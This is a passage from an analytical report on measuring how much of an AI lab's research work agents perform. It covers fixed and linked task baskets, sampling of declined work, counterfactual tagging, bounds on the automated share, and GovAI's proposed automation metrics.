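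To convert 3.1 agent-workdays into a share of work, an analyst needs to know how much human work an hour of agent running time replaces. If it replaces 12 minutes, agents do 0.62 workdays of human-equivalent work for each human workday, or 38% of the combined total. If it replaces one hour, they do 76%, and if it replaces five hours, 94%. The amount of human work replaced per hour also changes with the mix of tasks. If agents watch more runs overnight, running time rises a lot but human-equivalent hours rise only a little.

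Anthropic's measures for the same month differ widely. Wilmers and colleagues report that by August interactive agents at Anthropic were running for six hours for every hour that employees worked, or about 86% of the combined hours. Claude was leading only 26% of the company's AI research and development. The gap is large, even though the first figure covers the whole company and the second only part of it. Some of the agents' output may also have gone unread. Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

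## How to build weights for a mix of work that is changing

Several corrections can bring historical weights closer to the work a lab does now. The easier ones mainly require good record-keeping. Others rely on people's judgment of what the lab would have done without agents, which is harder to check.

### A fixed basket with a date on it

The simplest improvement is to state which period the weights come from and keep them fixed. A lab might randomly sample work items from the first half of 2025 and store each one with the hours people spent on it and a copy of the code from just before they started. Every later agent could then attempt the same items.

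The lab should also describe what the basket covers. *Design and Report Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) recommends that benchmark reports state what kind of work the tasks represent, how the test conditions differ from real ones and what the score leaves out. One of its examples is SWE-bench, which gives agents real problems from public software projects. A high score shows that an agent can write a fix that passes the benchmark's tests when given the code and a description of the problem. It is much weaker evidence that the agent can find out what a user wants or review someone else's fix. A basket of tickets has the same limitation, because somebody has already noticed each problem and decided it was worth solving.

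A fixed basket of tasks eventually stops being useful. Chan and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated all of Anthropic's cyber evaluations, and that answers to public benchmarks can leak into training data. Leakage is also a problem for a lab that trains models on its own code, because that code contains the finished work. The lab can exclude the sampled items from training, but it can't prevent saturation.

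### Linking new samples to old ones

A lab can replace an old basket without breaking the series if it measures both baskets with the same agents. Statistics Canada similarly links old and new baskets in the country's CPI, which it describes as a chain of fixed-basket indexes.

Suppose the example lab takes a new sample that matches its new mix of work. This year's agents leave people with 55.6% of the hours in the new basket, compared with 67% in the old one. A year later, better agents leave people with only 45% of the hours in the new basket. People's share has fallen to 0.45 / 0.556 = 0.81 of what it was, so the lab continues the old series at 0.67 × 0.81 = 0.54. The linked automated share rises from 33% to about 46%. If the lab had switched baskets without linking the series, its published automated share would have risen from 33% to 55%, and about half of that increase would have come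 from the switch.

The lab should link the time left to people rather than the automated share. When agents could do everything in the new basket, a series that linked the time left would reach 100%, but one that scaled the share would reach only 74%. Neither linked series describes what agents do in any particular year, so the lab should also publish the unlinked figure.

The IMF's *Updating CPI Weights and Linking New to Previous CPI Series* recommends updating weights at least every five years and preferably collecting prices for both baskets over a full year, because a single month might be unusual. In its example, an agency surveys households in 2015, works on the results in 2016, collects prices in 2017 and starts the new index in January 2018, when the weights are at least two years old. Canada updated its basket every five years, then every two, and switched to yearly updates when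 the pandemic began, according to testimony on openparliament.ca.

Even yearly updates may be too slow for an AI lab. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the share of individual Codex users who submitted at least one task equivalent to more than eight hours of human work rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. Sampling every quarter seems sensible, although the lab should probably link only once a year to limit chain drift.

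A statistical agency can't go back and collect last year's price for a pear, but a lab that has kept last year's agent, with its tools, can still run it on this year's tasks. The lab therefore doesn't need a year of overlap to link the scores. It can't recover hours that nobody logged, though, so it has to start tracking people's time before it needs the data.

When measurement methods change, the old and new versions need to overlap too. In the June 2026 edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) sampled data at a higher rate and added a classifier for the output of each conversation. Such changes can improve a series, but the only reliable way to measure their effect on the results is to run both versions on the same month of data.

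Between samples, an analyst has to carry the old weights forward. For a time log, the IMF's two options amount to assuming either that the lab does the same amount of each kind of work as before or that people still divide their time the same way. The first is right if the elasticity of substitution is zero, and the second if it is 1. In the example lab, tests and tools took 10% of people's time before agents. They would now take 3% (20 of 670 hours) if the amount of work had stayed the same, but they still take 10%, as the second assumption implies. Deciding and reviewing rose from 20% to 30% of people's time, almost exactly as the first assumption implies. Since neither assumption fits both kinds of work, the lab would do better to take a new sample.

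### Sampling the work that nobody did

A new sample still contains only work that someone did. To learn about the rest, a lab can draw random samples from its declined tickets, its rejected experiment proposals and the parts of its code that no test covers. It can then ask engineers who know each project whether the work would be worth doing if it took a day of their own time, an hour or ten minutes, plus any compute. The lab should specify amounts because most engineers would accept more tests if they took no time or compute.

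Suppose the example lab has 400 declined tickets for tests and tools, each of which would take about five hours by hand. It samples 40, and engineers consider 12 of them worth doing at the full cost of using an agent. Across the backlog, that would be 120 tickets, or 600 human-equivalent hours. The lab already did 100 hours of this work a year, so the total would rise to 700 hours, a growth factor of 7. But with a sample this small, the number of worthwhile tickets could easily be from 65 to 175, which gives a growth factor between about 4 and 10.

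Analysts may also mistakenly count the backlog more than once. If the 400 tickets built up over four years and agents clear the worthwhile ones in one year, only about 30 new worthwhile tickets will arrive each year after that. These add 150 hours a year, so the growth factor falls from 7 to 2.5.

The lab should also have agents attempt the worthwhile tickets. This is the only way to find out whether skipped work is easier or harder for them than the work in the records. Grading takes more effort than usual because there is no human result for comparison. The lab could also run a few randomly chosen skipped ablations and count how many change a decision, to test whether skipping them was right.

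Even a careful sample of the backlog will be incomplete. Managers decline some tickets because they are duplicates or bad ideas, and engineers often don't file requests they expect a manager to decline. People may file many more requests if they know an agent will pick up whatever is on the list. Because many skipped ideas were never listed, researchers could keep a two-week diary of ideas they considered and decided against, but this would still miss experiments that nobody thought about because they seemed out of reach.

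### Recording what would have happened without agents

Once people use agents regularly, a lab can collect evidence about added work as it happens. Whoever gives an agent a task could answer a short question about whether anyone would have done it in the next six months without agents. The answer options should include "yes, but a smaller version", because much of the added work is extra tests or experiments within an existing project. Combined with estimates of human-equivalent hours, the answers would give the new work's share of all work and the fraction of the new work that agents do. The earlier calculation had to take the share from a staff survey and guess the fraction.

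Tagging every task gives a lab a larger sample and more detailed answers than a survey, but people can still be wrong about what they would have done. METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The review criticized the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions, and noted that calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get.

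Plans from before a lab had agents provide a partial check on which work is tagged as added. Suppose people tag 300 human-equivalent hours as added work, and an audit finds that a fifth of those hours went to items in such a plan. The lab might not have done all of those items without agents, since few teams finish everything they plan. If it used to complete 60% of its planned work, about 36 of the 300 hours (300 × 0.2 × 0.6) were probably work it would have done anyway, which leaves 264 hours of added work. An item's absence from the plan doesn't show that it was added work, because labs do plenty of work that was never in a plan.

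A small experiment would be more convincing. The lab could randomly choose some low-stakes tasks that people have tagged as added, withhold agents from them for a few months, and see whether anyone does them by hand. The result would still be somewhat too low if people waited for the agents to come back.

Tags can also show how much work the old lists of declined tasks missed. If only a quarter of the tasks that people tag as added appear in those lists, an estimate based on the lists may need to be about four times as large. This correction assumes that the unlisted work returns at the same rate as before, which is doubtful when agents are improving quickly.

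The tags will become less reliable over time. An engineer who has never worked without agents has little basis for saying what the team would have done without them, and if agents hadn't existed, the company might have hired very different people after a few years. Labs that want this information should start collecting it soon.

### Four sets of weights side by side

A lab that has these data can report several sets of weights together. In the table, an engineer costs $150 an hour, and agents cost $15 per human-equivalent hour of work. Spending excludes compute for experiments. The value weights are the same as before.

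| Kind of work | Human-equivalent hours | Current human time | Spending | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core training and serving code | 22% | 30% | 29% | 31% |
| Ablations | 33% | 30% | 31% | 32% |
| Tests and tools | 28% | 10% | 13% | 14% |
| Deciding and reviewing | 17% | 30% | 28% | 23% |
| Automated share with these weights | 44.4% | 30.5% | 32.8% | 34.9% |

Tests and tools make up 28% of the work but only 10% of people's time and 14% of the value, so any one column would give a poor idea of how this kind of work has changed.

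Each column needs different data and can be wrong independently of the others. Human-equivalent hours depend on estimates of how long people would have needed, time logs miss the work that agents have taken over, and value weights involve a lot of judgment. Spending is the easiest to measure but can change very quickly. Agents account for 7% of the spending in the table. If the lab's use of them doubled every month, as Emberson found recently happened at OpenAI, their share would reach 39% in three months.

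Calculating one column from another saves effort, but an error in the score can change the result a lot. If people spend 100 hours on tests and tools, and agents can do 80% of this work, the total is 100 / (1 − 0.8) = 500 human-equivalent hours. This works in the example because the score is exact. If the true score were 70%, the total would be 333 hours and the lab's overall automated share would be 39%. If it were 90%, the total would be 1,000 hours and the share would be 57%. The closer agents are to doing all of a kind of work, the less an analyst can learn about its size from the time people still spend on it.

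### Bounds when growth is unknown

An analyst who has only historical weights can still calculate a range for the automated share, given a limit on how unevenly the work has grown. In the example lab, that limit might be that no kind of work has grown more than five times as much as any other.

To find the highest possible share, the analyst sorts the kinds of work by the fraction of each that agents can do. The analyst then calculates the share with the most automatable kind increased fivefold and the others unchanged, then with the top two increased fivefold, and so on. The largest result is the upper bound. Repeating the process from the least automatable kind and taking the smallest result gives the lower bound.

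| Work that grows fivefold | Hours done by agents | Total hours | Automated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and tools | 650 | 1,400 | 46.4% |
| Tests and tools, ablations | 1,250 | 2,600 | **48.1%** |
| Tests and tools, ablations, core code | 1,650 | 4,200 | 39.3% |
| Deciding and reviewing | 330 | 1,800 | **18.3%** |
| Deciding and reviewing, core code | 730 | 3,400 | 21.5% |
| Deciding and reviewing, core code, ablations | 1,330 | 4,600 | 28.9% |

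The share therefore lies between 18% and 48%. Growth in one kind of work raises the overall share only if agents do a larger fraction of that work than of the total. The share is highest when every kind of work in which agents do more than 48% has grown as much as possible and every kind in which they do less has grown as little as possible, so there is no need to try other combinations. This saves little effort with four kinds of work, but a few hundred categories would have far too many combinations to check.

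Statisticians use a similar method when some people are more likely than others to end up in a sample and nobody knows by how much. *Shape-constrained partial identification of a population mean* (2017) describes how to find the weights that make the average as large or as small as possible. *An Interval Estimation Approach to Sample Selection Bias* (Tudball, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) shows that facts about the whole population, such as survey response rates, can narrow the range between those two averages.

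Some measurements narrow the range much more than others. Suppose the example lab knows that each kind of work is between one and five times its old size. If it also learns that the total has grown by a factor of 1.8, the range narrows only from 18–48% to 18–47%. If it instead learns from calendars and review logs that deciding and reviewing work has at most doubled, the lower bound rises from 18% to 26%. A lab with little time for measurement should probably start by measuring the work that agents can't do.

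The fivefold limit is a guess, and the range depends heavily on it. A twofold limit gives a range of 27–40%, and a tenfold limit gives 12–55%. The bounds also assume that, within each category, agents do the same fraction of the added work as of the old work. If agents did all of the added ablations, tests and tools, the lab's share would be 57%, which is outside the fivefold range. Sampling skipped work is the best way to check this assumption. Completely new kinds of work need a separate allowance.

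### GovAI's measures

Other measures avoid task weights. A March 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues proposes 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research. Of these, researcher time allocation, headcount, the distribution of compute, and capital's share of spending describe the organization as a whole, but benchmarks and staff surveys still produce separate results for different tasks, which someone has to combine. None of the 14 metrics samples work that a lab left undone.

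To measure time allocation, software would sort what researchers do on their screens into activities and report the mean and median percentage of time spent on each. The proposed list of activities separates ordinary research from directing agents, reviewing their output and fixing their mistakes. Chan and colleagues consider a shift toward these supervisory activities strong evidence of automation. The list would let the example lab separate time spent reviewing agents' work from time spent deciding what to research.

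Like most time logs, the metric misses work that agents do without supervision. The software would also miss the time researchers spend thinking away from their desks. A change in company priorities could shift how people spend their time even if automation stayed the same.

Capital share is the percentage of research spending that goes to compute. It is easier to collect, since companies already track compute and labor costs. This share should rise as AI takes over work from people. But experiments and training runs also use compute, and METR notes that experiments are a substantial part of the cost of frontier research.

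Suppose a lab spends $150,000 on staff and $60,000 on compute for experiments, so its capital share is 29%. If it adds $12,000 worth of agents that do 44% of its work, the share rises only to 32%. If it instead uses no agents and triples its experiments, the share rises to 55%. If compute prices halve for the lab with agents, its share drops to 19%, below where it started. A rising capital share is therefore weak evidence of automation unless the lab separates the compute that runs its agents from the rest. Chan and colleagues suggest combining the capital share with data on how the lab divides its compute, which would help considerably.

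OpenAI's comparison of agent use with labor costs, which is similar to capital share, appears in a November 2026 report that also covers where researchers spend their time.

Headcount could even move in the wrong direction. Chan and colleagues point out that human labor may become more valuable before full automation, so a lab might hire more people while agents take over much of its staff's old work. Another metric is a list of actions that agents may take without approval, which requires no data on hours. But it counts a permission that agents use once a year the same as one they use every few minutes, and the written rules may differ from what people allow in practice.

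Their proposed survey on high-stakes decisions would cover some of what these totals miss. Respondents would report how AI contributed to choices such as launching a training run or dividing compute among teams. These decisions take few hours, so they have little weight in a time log, but they can matter more than months of routine work. Surveying them separately is a crude way to weight work by value, though people might understate AI's role to protect their reputations.

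None of these measures uses task weights, so they can't show which work has changed. A lab with a rising capital share can't tell from that figure whether its agents are writing more tests or taking over core code, so it can't predict what a better agent would do next. Chan and colleagues also warn that most of their metrics measure automation that has already happened. If a single human task is holding back research, automating it might barely change the metrics even though progress speeds up dramatically.

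Companies would collect most of these figures themselves, and some might understate automation for fear of government intervention. Outside reviewers can help, but they can't always show the public why they reached their conclusions, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment illustrate. An auditor can check capital share against the company's accounts. It is much harder to check whether an engineer would have skipped a task without agents, even with full access to the lab.
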